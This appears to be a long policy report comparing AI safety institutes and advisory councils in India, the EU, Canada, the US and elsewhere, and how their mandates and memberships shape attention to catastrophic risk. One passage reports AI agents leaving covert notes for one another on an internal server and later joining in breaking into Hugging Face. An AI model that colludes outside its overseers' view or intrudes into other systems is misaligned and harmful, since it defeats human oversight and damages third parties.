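| Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Monitor and test AI, share information | A$29.9 million | Recruitment of specialist testers | Mentioned |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Enforce the AI Act and support European AI | €46.5 million to set up | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Acted on |
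| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of research institutions | Safety and development | Unclear | Representing China abroad | Analysed by a member |

The last column applies the attention scale to each body's publications and to official statements about its work. For the EU AI Office, "acted on" replaces the top step of the scale, because the office can require developers to deal with a risk, while the other bodies can only recommend that they do so.

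### What the host predicts

The agency that hosts a safety institute predicts the form of the institute's work fairly well. Japan's institute opened in February 2024 at an agency that also runs the national examinations for computer engineers, and its best-known products resemble teaching material. In September 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

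Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute. The centre already had a grant for research on trustworthy technology. A conference that Singapore hosted in 2025 produced a research agenda, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and discusses dangerous abilities and loss of control in some detail.

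The EU AI Office is part of a body that makes and enforces rules, so its main safety document sets out what companies have to do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 commits signatories that make the most capable models to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's obligations in some other way. No other body in the table has comparable power over companies.

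The EU AI Office has a mixed mandate. One of its five original units dealt with AI safety and another with innovation. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal also combines the two aims. According to *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a yearly review by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, the proposal would extend the deadlines for key requirements of the AI Act and drop some of those requirements, while centralizing oversight of complex AI systems in the office. The office would therefore gain authority over rules that the proposal loosens.

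An institute's host department is a much poorer guide to how seriously the institute takes catastrophic risk. Canada, Australia and India all put their institutes under departments that promote industry or technology, and all three rely heavily on powerful models from abroad, but their institutes have started with different priorities.

Canada's industry department launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with the stated task of understanding the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them. The institute received about 2% of a C$2.4 billion budget package for the country's AI sector.

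Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced an institute a year later, with work to begin in early 2026. Its job advertisements, as quoted on the personal blog hey.paris, listed weapons misuse, "enhanced cyber capabilities" and "loss-of-control scenarios". This list resembles the British institute's, although Australia trains no frontier models and its institute has a small fraction of the British budget. The advertisements show what officials intended to study, which is weaker evidence than published tests.

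India's institute has mostly funded work on bias, privacy and fake media.

### What the purpose clause predicts

The purpose clause doesn't distinguish between these three either, because all of them concern protection from harm. An institute with a commercial aim can still study severe risks. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and its director described it as a partner for Korean companies that would reduce the risks holding them back in world markets. The science ministry listed loss of control among the dangers the institute would study. South Korea's AI law combines the two aims in its title, the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust.

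Japan adopted a law in May 2025 that openly promotes AI and relies on non-binding guidelines. According to CFG, Japan's safety institute had by then joined the British and American institutes in expressing concern about chemical and biological misuse, cybercrime and loss of control.

China's association is the hardest to classify. Its members, which include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. This may only reflect what each audience expects, but it means the English name, which was written for foreigners, is not enough to classify the body. The more substantial work on extreme risk has come from members, and the association has less visible output of its own. In July 2025 Shanghai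 AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, including biological misuse and loss of control.

A mixed mandate may most clearly affect which risks an institute chooses to lead on. In July 2025 the international network of institutes published a joint exercise in testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, problems that a bank or shop would face as soon as it started using an agent. Britain's AI Security Institute led the part on cyberattacks. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the EU also took part. One exercise is weak evidence, and Singapore's researchers may simply have known more about fraud and leaks, but the division between Singapore and Britain is what one would expect from their mandates.

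### A safety institute inside India's growth programme

The contrast between an institute's task and its host's is sharpest in India. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 "to bolster India's global leadership in AI" and to spread its benefits across society, according to a call for partners by IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission. That is a competitiveness mandate with a social aim attached. The institute belongs to the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, and its own mandate is about risk. Its purpose is to ensure that people in India develop and use AI safely, protecting citizens "from any harm from the use of AI".

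The institute has four duties, none of which mentions growth. It must promote research on Indian tools and benchmarks for reducing AI risks, write frameworks suited to India, train people, and strengthen the country's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems", which could include frontier models.

However, the institute was part of a much larger effort to develop AI in India. The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced it in January 2025 at the same event as the availability of more than 18,000 graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) and a call for Indian foundation models, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it allotted about ₹10,372 crore (roughly US$1.25 billion), of which the Safe and Trusted pillar received ₹20.46 crore (about US$2.5 million). That is 0.2% of the total, a tenth of the share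 of Canada's growth package that went to the Canadian institute.

With so little money, the institute could hardly become a testing laboratory like Britain's. It is a hub that allots projects to universities, companies and other partners, each of which sets up a "cell" to do its share. The first eight projects, which the ministry chose before the institute existed, covered subjects such as reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining models' decisions and making models forget data, according to an answer to India's upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). A second call drew more than 400 proposals. The winners included work on gender bias in agricultural AI and tools for securing generative AI (Press Information Bureau, 2025). None of the published themes concerns weapons or loss of control, though the security tools might touch on them.

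The list of duties explains these choices better than the purpose clause does. Protecting citizens from "any harm" would justify research on pathogens as easily as research on caste bias. But in the January 2025 announcement the government also asked for research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. An institute with that instruction will look for harms that differ between countries, whereas a model that helps someone make a nerve agent is about as dangerous in India as in Britain.

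There is a good case for India's choice. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing firm AiEnsured says that foreign models need testing for Indian conditions, including regional accents, gender, caste and religion. British and American testers have little reason to do that work, but their results on biological misuse are useful everywhere. If other governments share those results in time, a small institute gains more by testing for local problems that others don't cover.

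### How India's guidelines rank innovation and restraint

The Indian government published its main AI policy text, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote it for the electronics and IT ministry.

The committee's terms of reference gave it five tasks: to recommend a framework that "promotes innovation and adoption of AI in India while mitigating the risks", justify an Indian approach, build trust so that AI would support long-term growth, give companies guidance to help them do business and compete globally, and offer principles to regulators. One of the five mentions risk, so the mandate is mixed but leans towards growth.

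The committee set out seven principles, or "sutras", which it adapted from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank. The third is "Innovation over Restraint", under which the committee wrote: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The seventh covers safety, resilience and sustainability.

Read strictly, this rule applies only when policies are otherwise equal, so it cannot justify choosing a policy that exposes people to a known danger over one that protects them. The word "responsible" limits it further. The committee also wrote that innovation should reduce potential harm, and its first principle is that the benefits of AI will not arrive at scale without trust.

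The rule has more force when nobody knows how large a danger is. A regulator who cannot demonstrate a harm may treat the options as otherwise equal, and the rule then favours letting the technology proceed, whereas a precautionary principle would favour waiting. Catastrophic risks from future models are nearly always uncertain, so the rule could decide most of the important cases involving them, even though it sounds like a tie-breaker.

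The committee took a similar approach elsewhere in the guidelines. It wanted India's risk assessment framework to rely on "empirical evidence of harm". It advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless necessary. It judged that India didn't need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". Evidence of past harm is a sensible basis for rules on biased lending, where many small cases accumulate, but it works badly for a disaster that has never happened. That is why California's working group argued from what people could foresee.

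The government's February 2026 summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed the priority of innovation over restraint among the guidelines' main points but omitted the qualification "all other things being equal". A critique published by The Wire similarly read the principle as placing speed of deployment ahead of precaution and safeguards for rights. The critics also objected that the committee relied on voluntary self-regulation even where the state uses AI in welfare and policing. That criticism is fair with regard to new obligations, but the committee did want regulators to enforce existing laws promptly, and it expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured.

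The mandate cannot fully explain this emphasis. An earlier subcommittee, working under the government's principal scientific adviser, wrote a draft that the ministry released in January 2025. The drafting committee had the same terms of reference and later included all three of the subcommittee's named members, including Ravindran. Yet Analytics Insight's *India Adopts Hands-Off AI Governance to Boost Innovation* reported that the emphasis had moved from reducing risks to "innovation with guardrails".

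More than 2,500 responses to the draft arrived in between, many of them from industry. The central bank published its seven principles, and the electronics ministry, which is responsible for promoting AI, took over the writing. Any of these might account for the change. According to Ravindran, the committee avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want to seem to companies to be throttling adoption. The political mood abroad had also changed. The Takshashila Institution concluded that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025.

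### What the guidelines recommend on loss of control

Despite that ranking, the committee treated loss of control more directly than the UK AI Council or the American security commission had. It listed loss of control as one of six categories of AI risk, warned that it could disrupt public order and safety, and devoted a short section to reducing it.

The committee argued that because AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict, people need to be able to review and override their outputs at critical decision points, before any harm occurs. Some systems, such as those used in high-speed share trading, act too quickly for a human supervisor to intervene in time. For these, the committee suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and limits built into the system. In critical sectors it also wanted regular testing, audit trails and reporting, so that operators notice early when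 a system leaves its intended bounds.

These are sound measures for a system that is fast or erratic, but they are less adequate for one that conceals what it is doing. A circuit breaker stops a trading program because the program has no strategy for getting round it. The British institute's tests for deception and self-copying address the possibility that a model might work against the people supervising it, which the committee's section on loss of control does not discuss.

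A separate passage on foresight comes closer. In it, the committee warned that advanced systems might create "covert protocols", or collaborate in ways that worsen security problems and lead to a loss of control. Events in 2026 made this warning look well judged. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), co-written by the committee's chair, describes how copies of an unreleased model at a leading AI company learned to leave one another notes on an internal server. In a later test, roughly 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of openly available AI research.

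The guidelines rate as "analysed" on the attention scale. The committee's recommendation on loss of control is firm: "Require human oversight and other safeguards to mitigate loss of control risks", especially in critical infrastructure. The other five recommendations on reducing risk begin with softer verbs such as "develop", "encourage" and "guide". But the committee did not say who should impose the requirement. On a generous reading, it meant the sector regulators, which it expected to enforce rules in their own fields. The action plan includes an incident database and a study of gaps in the law but no step on loss of control. The committee's examples of malicious use and threats to national security also leave out chemical and biological weapons.

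### How India's position moved in 2026

The committee had recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries. By April 2026 the government had formed an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group. Although the new name added an economic aim, the group planned to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the makers of large language models, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). Five months earlier, the drafting committee had thought a separate law unnecessary.

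The safety institute grew more slowly. That September, Ravindran and Joshi praised India's governance guidelines but wrote that the country still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". They also proposed compulsory incident reporting, whereas the guidelines had envisaged a database to which organisations would report voluntarily and without fear of penalties. In October, Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur had complained of a lack of Indian benchmarks, which were among the first things the institute was supposed to produce. An opinion article published the same month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), argued that India needed a safety institute, although it officially already had one.

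Ministers changed their position too. In September the government still saw no reason to slow India's AI work, which it said focused on applications and models suited to people's needs. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month and called safety "the most important point", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He spoke at most length about the danger of deepfakes, and he expected industry to be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). By 6 December the paper was overdue, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

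The minister, the ruling party and the institute's written task stayed the same during these months, but the evidence from abroad changed, so timing explains this shift better than the mandate does. The committee had allowed for such a shift in its guidelines by advising the government to adopt new laws as risks and capabilities emerged, though only as a long-term step.

Another explanation for India's earlier priorities is its place in the industry. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said India is not pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, argued similarly in Business Standard, favouring binding rules on uses such as hiring, credit and insurance, and voluntary rules for the models themselves until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier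 scale. Importing models clearly influences what a government worries about. But Australia also imports its models and still advertised for specialists in weapons misuse and loss of control, so a country's market position leaves its institute some choice.

### Do mixed mandates blunt safety work?

The case against mixed mandates is partly that safety gets less money and attention. When one programme pursues both growth and safety, growth usually has more supporters and quicker results. A minister can announce a number of new chips, but a successful safety test has no visible result to announce. India's 0.2% share for safety is the most extreme example here, and Canada's 2% is also low.

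A mixed mandate can also influence which safety work staff choose. Bias tests, watermarks and evaluation guides serve both aims because they reduce harm and make AI easier to sell, while a finding that a popular model is too dangerous to release serves only safety. Staff who have to justify themselves to a growth programme can therefore drift towards work that serves both aims without anyone telling them to. The Indian project list and Singapore's choice of fraud and data leaks are consistent with this account but don't prove it, since those subjects also deserve attention for their own sake.

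CFG found that the EU AI Office still had no head of its safety unit and no chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. The British taskforce had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days, and the American institute hired its head of AI safety within 74. CFG concluded that the Commission had given the office a safety institute's duties as an afterthought, and suggested leaving that work to a new scientific institution. The office was also busy preparing to enforce a large and complicated law, so its innovation aim was probably not the main cause of the delay.

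Defenders of mixed mandates reply that an institute without regulatory powers depends on the goodwill of companies and politicians. Companies lend it unreleased models voluntarily, and they may be more willing to do so if its job includes helping them. Politicians who want growth will protect a body that contributes to it. The director of South Korea's institute made this case when he promised companies that it would be a partner, and the American centre provides some evidence for it. After the commerce secretary added competitiveness to the centre's aims, its agreements with developers rose from two to five, and the administration requested a larger budget for it.

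The evidence on access is mixed. Some AI companies told CFG they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, which suggests that competence attracts developers at least as much as a friendly mandate. Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that working closely with companies puts the institutes' independence at risk, as critics of the first institutes had warned.

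Political support is a stronger argument for a combined mandate, but it protects the organisation more reliably than it protects the safety work. The IndiaAI Mission has had steady backing and entered a second phase in 2026, which prioritised research, the spread of AI and its use by small businesses (telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026)). Critics of India's safety institute were meanwhile still asking for independent testers. Commentary at hey.paris recommended giving Australia's institute a basis in legislation, on the grounds that the American institute had depended on the goodwill of whoever held office.

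The EU AI Office already has a legal duty to supervise the most capable models. The Commission could not end that supervision to help European companies grow unless Parliament and the member states changed the AI Act. This duty may matter more than whether the office also promotes innovation. An official who must by law examine a dangerous model can pursue both safety and innovation in a way that an official with a small grant budget and a request to support the national AI mission cannot.

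## Who is appointed under each kind of mandate?

A safety institute hires full-time staff, while members of an advisory committee usually keep their jobs elsewhere, so some may work for companies that stand to gain or lose from the committee's advice. Among six national AI bodies, membership depends less on the purpose clause than on the membership rules and who makes the appointments, although committees with different purposes should have noticeably different members if a mandate shapes advice partly through appointments.

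### What the rules demand

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 contains the main American rules on advisory committee membership. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it performs. The government must also ensure that neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice. The Act sets no quotas. Because it ties balance to a committee's functions, the committee's mandate affects what counts as fair membership. A committee set up to promote an industry can probably include more people from that industry than one set up to protect the public.

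Congress set detailed membership requirements for NAIAC. According to NIST, its members must bring perspectives from universities, companies in different sectors, federal laboratories and nonprofit groups, including civil rights and disability rights organisations. The Secretary of Commerce must also consider recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientists and the defence and law enforcement communities. The order that created the current PCAST is much less specific. In the passage AERA quotes, it requires members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise" in science, technology, education and innovation.

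NAIAC's members serve either as special government employees or as representatives. The secretary appoints special government employees for their own expertise. They are subject to conflict-of-interest law and must file a confidential financial disclosure every year and complete ethics training. Representatives are appointed to speak for a particular interest, such as a trade union or an industry association. They do not have the same duties, because they are expected to take a side.

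Knowing whether a member serves as an expert or represents an organisation helps readers interpret that member's opinion, but outsiders can rarely find out. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) lists members' job titles but not their legal capacities, so the public cannot tell whether a Google executive sat on the committee as an expert or on Google's behalf. Members' disclosures are also confidential. As a further safeguard, the charter excludes members with a conflict of interest on a question from the quorum for it.

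All members of Britain's AI Council served as individuals and did not formally speak for their organisations, according to the government's page *AI Council*. This rule lets an employee disagree with their company, but the company still has an interest in the result.

Governments also differ in how they find members. Two British cabinet ministers confirmed the AI Council's membership. Ireland invited people to express interest in joining its AI Advisory Council, and did so again before updating the membership list in November 2024, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. An open call lets people whom ministers don't already know apply, although ministers still choose the members.

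The power to appoint usually includes the power to dismiss, so a requirement for balanced membership gives a committee little protection if all its members are dismissed. Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the US government has dismissed hundreds of its volunteer science advisers since Trump returned to office.

### How to count the members

The six bodies are NAIAC as of May 2024, the UK AI Council, the French AI Commission, PCAST, Ireland's AI Advisory Council, and Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched in October 2026. Together they have 98 seats.

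Each seat belongs to one of five groups, based on the member's main job at the time. AI developers are companies, such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, that train leading general-purpose models. "Other industry" covers all other companies, as well as investors, law firms and trade associations. Academics include the staff of research institutes, civil society includes charities and trade unions, and public officials count as government. If a list gives only a former job, the seat is grouped by that job. If someone has both a university post and a company that makes or invests in AI, the seat is grouped by the company, because the committee's advice could affect the company's profits.

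Sanja Fidler, one of the Canadian members, is hard to classify. *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes Fidler as an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) calls Fidler a former Nvidia laboratory leader and links to news of Fidler's start-up, Veeda AI, which works on "world models", AI systems that simulate physical surroundings. Under the rule, Fidler counts as other industry because the start-up is a current business but does not train general-purpose models. Ajay Agrawal, who teaches at the same university and co-founded an investment firm, also counts as other industry. If university posts took priority, the Canadian council would have five members from industry and five academics, instead of seven and three.

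| Body | Mandate | AI developer | Other industry or investor | Academic | Civil society or labour | Government | Share from industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIAC, May 2024 | Competitiveness | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 52% |
| UK AI Council | Competitiveness | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 37% |
| French AI Commission, 2023 | Competitiveness | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 53% |
| PCAST, March 2026 | Competitiveness | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
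| Canada's National Council, October 2026 | Mixed | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 54% |
| Ireland's AI Advisory Council, November 2024 | Unclear | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 53% |

IBM and Nvidia could also be classed as developers because they train models. That would give NAIAC six developer seats and PCAST three, without changing the share from industry. The PCAST row covers the 13 people named in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). The White House said it would appoint more members. The row leaves out the council's co-chairs, who are the investor David Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. The French row covers the 15 people appointed in September 2023, including Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Joëlle Barral of Google.

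It is unclear whether Ireland's mandate is aimed at growth or risk because, apart from giving advice, the council's only function is to promote "trustworthy, ethical and person-centred AI" in public. When the council first met, the responsible minister hoped that Ireland would become a leading country in using AI for the benefit of its people, according to Irish Legal News' *Lawyers appointed to new AI Advisory Council*, but that ambition was not part of the council's task.

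### Does the mandate predict the mix?

A body's purpose clause is a poor predictor of its mix of members. Four of the six bodies drew between 52% and 54% of their members from industry, although two of them have competitiveness mandates, one has a mixed mandate and one has no clear type. Among the four bodies with competitiveness mandates, the industry share ranges from 37% to 92%. These percentages are rough, since a single appointment changes the share of a 13-member council by almost eight points, but the range is far too wide for a few debatable entries to explain.

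Written membership rules seem to matter more. Civil society and labour hold only nine of the 98 seats, and five of those are on NAIAC, whose founding law names nonprofit and civil society groups. PCAST, which only has to be "diverse", has none. Similarly, women's share of commission seats in Norway rose as gender quotas tightened. NAIAC's rule was not fully effective, though, because the law also mentions federal laboratories and none of the 23 members listed in May 2024 came from one.

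The person who makes the appointments matters too. PCAST is a good test because successive presidents have used it for much the same job, advising them on science and technology. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* compares the councils without their chairs:

| President | Members | Academics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
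| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump, second term, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

Apart from Trump's two councils, every PCAST since 2001 has had at least ten academic members. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told the magazine that the membership has historically reflected the president's priorities in science and technology. Yet Trump appointed both the council with 54% academics and the one with 8%, so the president's identity does not fully explain the mix either. The priorities were part of what changed between his two terms. AI and quantum information now rank first and second among the administration's research priorities, and most leading figures in AI work for companies.

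A stricter test would need a body whose only aim is to address risk, and none of the six qualifies. The evidence on risk bodies is mixed. The advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce had nobody from civil society at first, while two professors and the head of a think tank led California's working group. Risk bodies may also rely more on their staff, because they need people who can run tests.

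### Canada's new council

The Canadian council is the newest of the six and the only one with a clearly mixed mandate. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it will advise on developing the government's strategy, AI for All, further, "including accelerating adoption, fostering national champions, and building sovereign AI infrastructure". It will also advise on making AI safer, protecting democracy and ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI.

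Growth comes first in that description, and a shorter account further down the same announcement omits safety. It lists competitiveness, adoption, government transformation, talent, research and infrastructure as the areas the council will support. The strategy has precise growth targets, such as raising the share of businesses that use AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034 (Hislop, 2026, *Carney names AI council to advance Canada's AI strategy*). The council will therefore find it much easier to measure progress on adoption than on safety.

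The membership partly reflects the mixed mandate. It includes Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and governance. It also includes two venture investors, a former bank chief, the head of the country's largest pension fund manager, an adviser at McKinsey and a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare. The three members in the government group are a senator who used to be Carney's principal secretary, a former national security adviser, and Patrick Pichette, a former Google finance chief who sits on the council because he now runs a federal agency that buys technology.

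No member of the council comes from a trade union or a campaigning group, though other bodies may be meant to represent them. According to BNN Bloomberg, the council is at least the fourth on AI that the Liberal government has appointed, after groups on labour and culture, among others. A separate Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group advises on the risks of AI across the economy, according to ISED, Canada's industry department. Another advisory council, from 2019, deals with Canada's global leadership in AI and with economic growth. Canada thus has one body with a risk mandate, one with a mandate mainly about competitiveness and one with a mixed mandate. Comparing their members would test the mandate's effect better than comparing countries, because the same government appointed them all.

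A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, will support the new council. Carney plans to take an active part in setting its agenda, particularly where departments' responsibilities overlap. The council may therefore not discuss catastrophic risk, even though Bengio and Hadfield are members. Members of the older bodies may have more freedom to raise it, but they have less direct access to the prime minister.

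### Industry seats and silence on catastrophic risk

Among the three of the six bodies whose reports have a place on the attention scale, the one with the smallest share of industry members paid the least attention to catastrophe, although company employees might be expected to avoid a subject that could lead to regulation. The UK AI Council had 37% of its members from industry and scored "absent". NAIAC, with 52%, reached the top step in May 2024. The French commission, with 53%, reached "mentioned" at most.

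Industry's share of the seats does not explain much of the difference in recommendations. Two of the three reports came out within about two months of each other, from bodies with almost the same share of industry members, but fall at different points on the scale. NAIAC's later draft for the Trump administration left out mass harm, although the committee's membership had probably changed little. Three reports are too few to establish a pattern, however, and the British one came out almost two years before ChatGPT.

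Among the witnesses NAIAC cited in its safety findings, those closest to AI developers supported attention to long-term risk, while academics were more doubtful about catastrophic risk. The committee's footnotes cite Angela Jiang of OpenAI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a group that leading developers set up, for the point that AI safety includes both near-term and long-term risks. The two witnesses cited for its view that the evidence of catastrophic risk was speculative both worked at universities.

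Some leaders of AI companies are among those who warn of catastrophe most often. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Companies that sell chips, cloud services or ordinary software have less reason to raise the subject, and counting all companies as one group hides this difference. On the six bodies, AI developers hold 12 seats and the rest of industry holds 42.

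Three of the six members who contributed to NAIAC's findings came from the larger group and worked for Salesforce, IBM and the start-up Vera. The other three came from Microsoft, which counts as a developer, Stanford and the research institute Data & Society. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the full committee but did not contribute to the findings. He had co-written a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, including cyberattacks and weaponised drones. When only a few members draft a text, the full committee's membership doesn't reliably show who shaped it.

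People with prominent published work on catastrophic risk hold at least five of the 98 seats. Clark, Bengio and Hadfield have warned about it, while LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, who sits on PCAST, have written articles arguing that such fears are misplaced. Other members may have published less prominent work on the subject. Both of those who dismiss the danger sit on competitiveness bodies, as does one of the three who warn about it. The other two who warn about it sit on the mixed Canadian body.

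National ties explain these appointments at least as well as the mandates do. LeCun and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research. France appointed LeCun, who studied in Paris and thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, while Canada appointed Bengio, who studied and works in Montreal and thinks they are serious. Each government would probably have wanted its own most famous AI scientist regardless of the body's stated purpose.

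### Does industry capture advice?

Critics of industry seats argue that people who profit from a technology will steer advice about it towards measures they can accept, even if they don't keep any subject from being discussed. The best-known example in AI is the removal of "red lines" from the European High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, which Thomas Metzinger blamed on industry members. But the group later called for a ban on mass scoring, which suggests that those members either could not block strict measures or did not always want to.

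Better evidence comes from drug regulation, where votes are recorded. The health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied how members of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug committees voted between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for approval than members with no ties. Members who also had ties to that company's competitors showed no such bias. If the same holds for AI, NAIAC, with four competing developers, would be less prone to this bias than the UK AI Council, with one.

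The comparison has limits, because rival drug companies want different outcomes when a committee votes on a single product. AI developers compete for customers but may all oppose a costly testing law. Adding more of them to a committee would then strengthen the bias. Some developers favour rules, but a rule that a large company can easily afford may also hold back its smaller competitors.

Companies' defenders reply that the companies have much of the technical knowledge. Outsiders do not see unreleased models, and academics can rarely afford to train the largest ones. A committee without anyone from a developer might recommend tests that cannot work, or overlook a danger that engineers already know about. This is a strong argument for hearing from companies, but it does not explain many of the actual appointments. The two developer seats on Ireland's council belong to a privacy lawyer at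 OpenAI and a head of public policy at Amazon Web Services. They know a lot about regulation, but their jobs do not involve building models.

PCAST has a similar problem at a higher level. Its 13 appointees include leaders from Google, Nvidia, Meta, Dell, Oracle and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to FedScoop, and *Scientific American* put the chief executives' combined wealth at more than $900 billion. Three members have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but in electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and plasma physics. Trump left out Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), and nobody from Anthropic is on the list. The council thus has strong commercial interests in AI but lacks two of the developers that know most about the strongest models.

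Governments can also obtain companies' knowledge without giving them a vote. NAIAC invited company employees as witnesses, and its charter lets NIST appoint technical experts who do not vote or take part in deliberations. Gold reported that the Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned PCAST's report on AI risk, intends to consult frontier developers directly.

*Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) applied the same idea to Europe's rules for online platforms. The European Commission's general 2016 framework for expert groups includes the principles of transparency by default and fair representation. Vergnolle proposed a group of around 30 people to help enforce the platform rules, made up of independent experts, civil society organisations, national regulators and the Commission. Platforms would have no seats, but the Commission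 could fund the group with the supervision fees they already pay. The case for excluding companies is strongest for such a group, because it would help investigate them. A committee that advises on national strategy has less reason to exclude companies, but just as much reason to disclose their interests.

How much members' interests matter also depends on who writes the reports. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. If the staff supply the facts, the members mainly contribute judgement, such as whether a danger justifies a delay. Company leaders have no special advantage in making these judgements, and their interests are most likely to affect the outcome through them.

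Staff may not make up for every gap in the membership. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March 2026 that PCAST did not have "a single biologist". Seven months later, the White House asked the council to assess AI's risks to biosecurity. Trump could still appoint a biologist, since the council had empty seats.

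## Do the same advisers say different things when asked a different question?

Advisory bodies with different tasks also have different members, so counting seats cannot separate the influence of advisers' beliefs from that of the government's questions. Canada came closer to separating them in autumn 2025, when it divided eight subjects among 28 advisers in the same month. It later published what they wrote.

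### Eight themes in one month

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, announced the AI Strategy Task Force on 26 September 2025. Its advice would feed into a new national strategy, meant to "position Canada at the forefront of this revolution" (Government of Canada, 2025). The exercise therefore aimed at competitiveness, with safety as one theme among eight. Solomon assigned four members each to research and talent, scaling up companies, safe AI and public trust, and education, and three each to adoption, commercialisation, infrastructure, and security. Members had October to consult their networks and were to report in November.

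Each group also had its own questions, 26 in all, which appear in an annex to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Only two contain the word "risk", one for the safety group and one for the security group. All three safety questions are also about trust, such as how Canada could build public trust in AI "while addressing the risks" it presents. The security group had more room to discuss mass harm, because ministers asked it about emerging security risks and how to mitigate "future threats". Ministers asked the commercialisation group how Canada could grow globally competitive AI companies and keep ownership of them.

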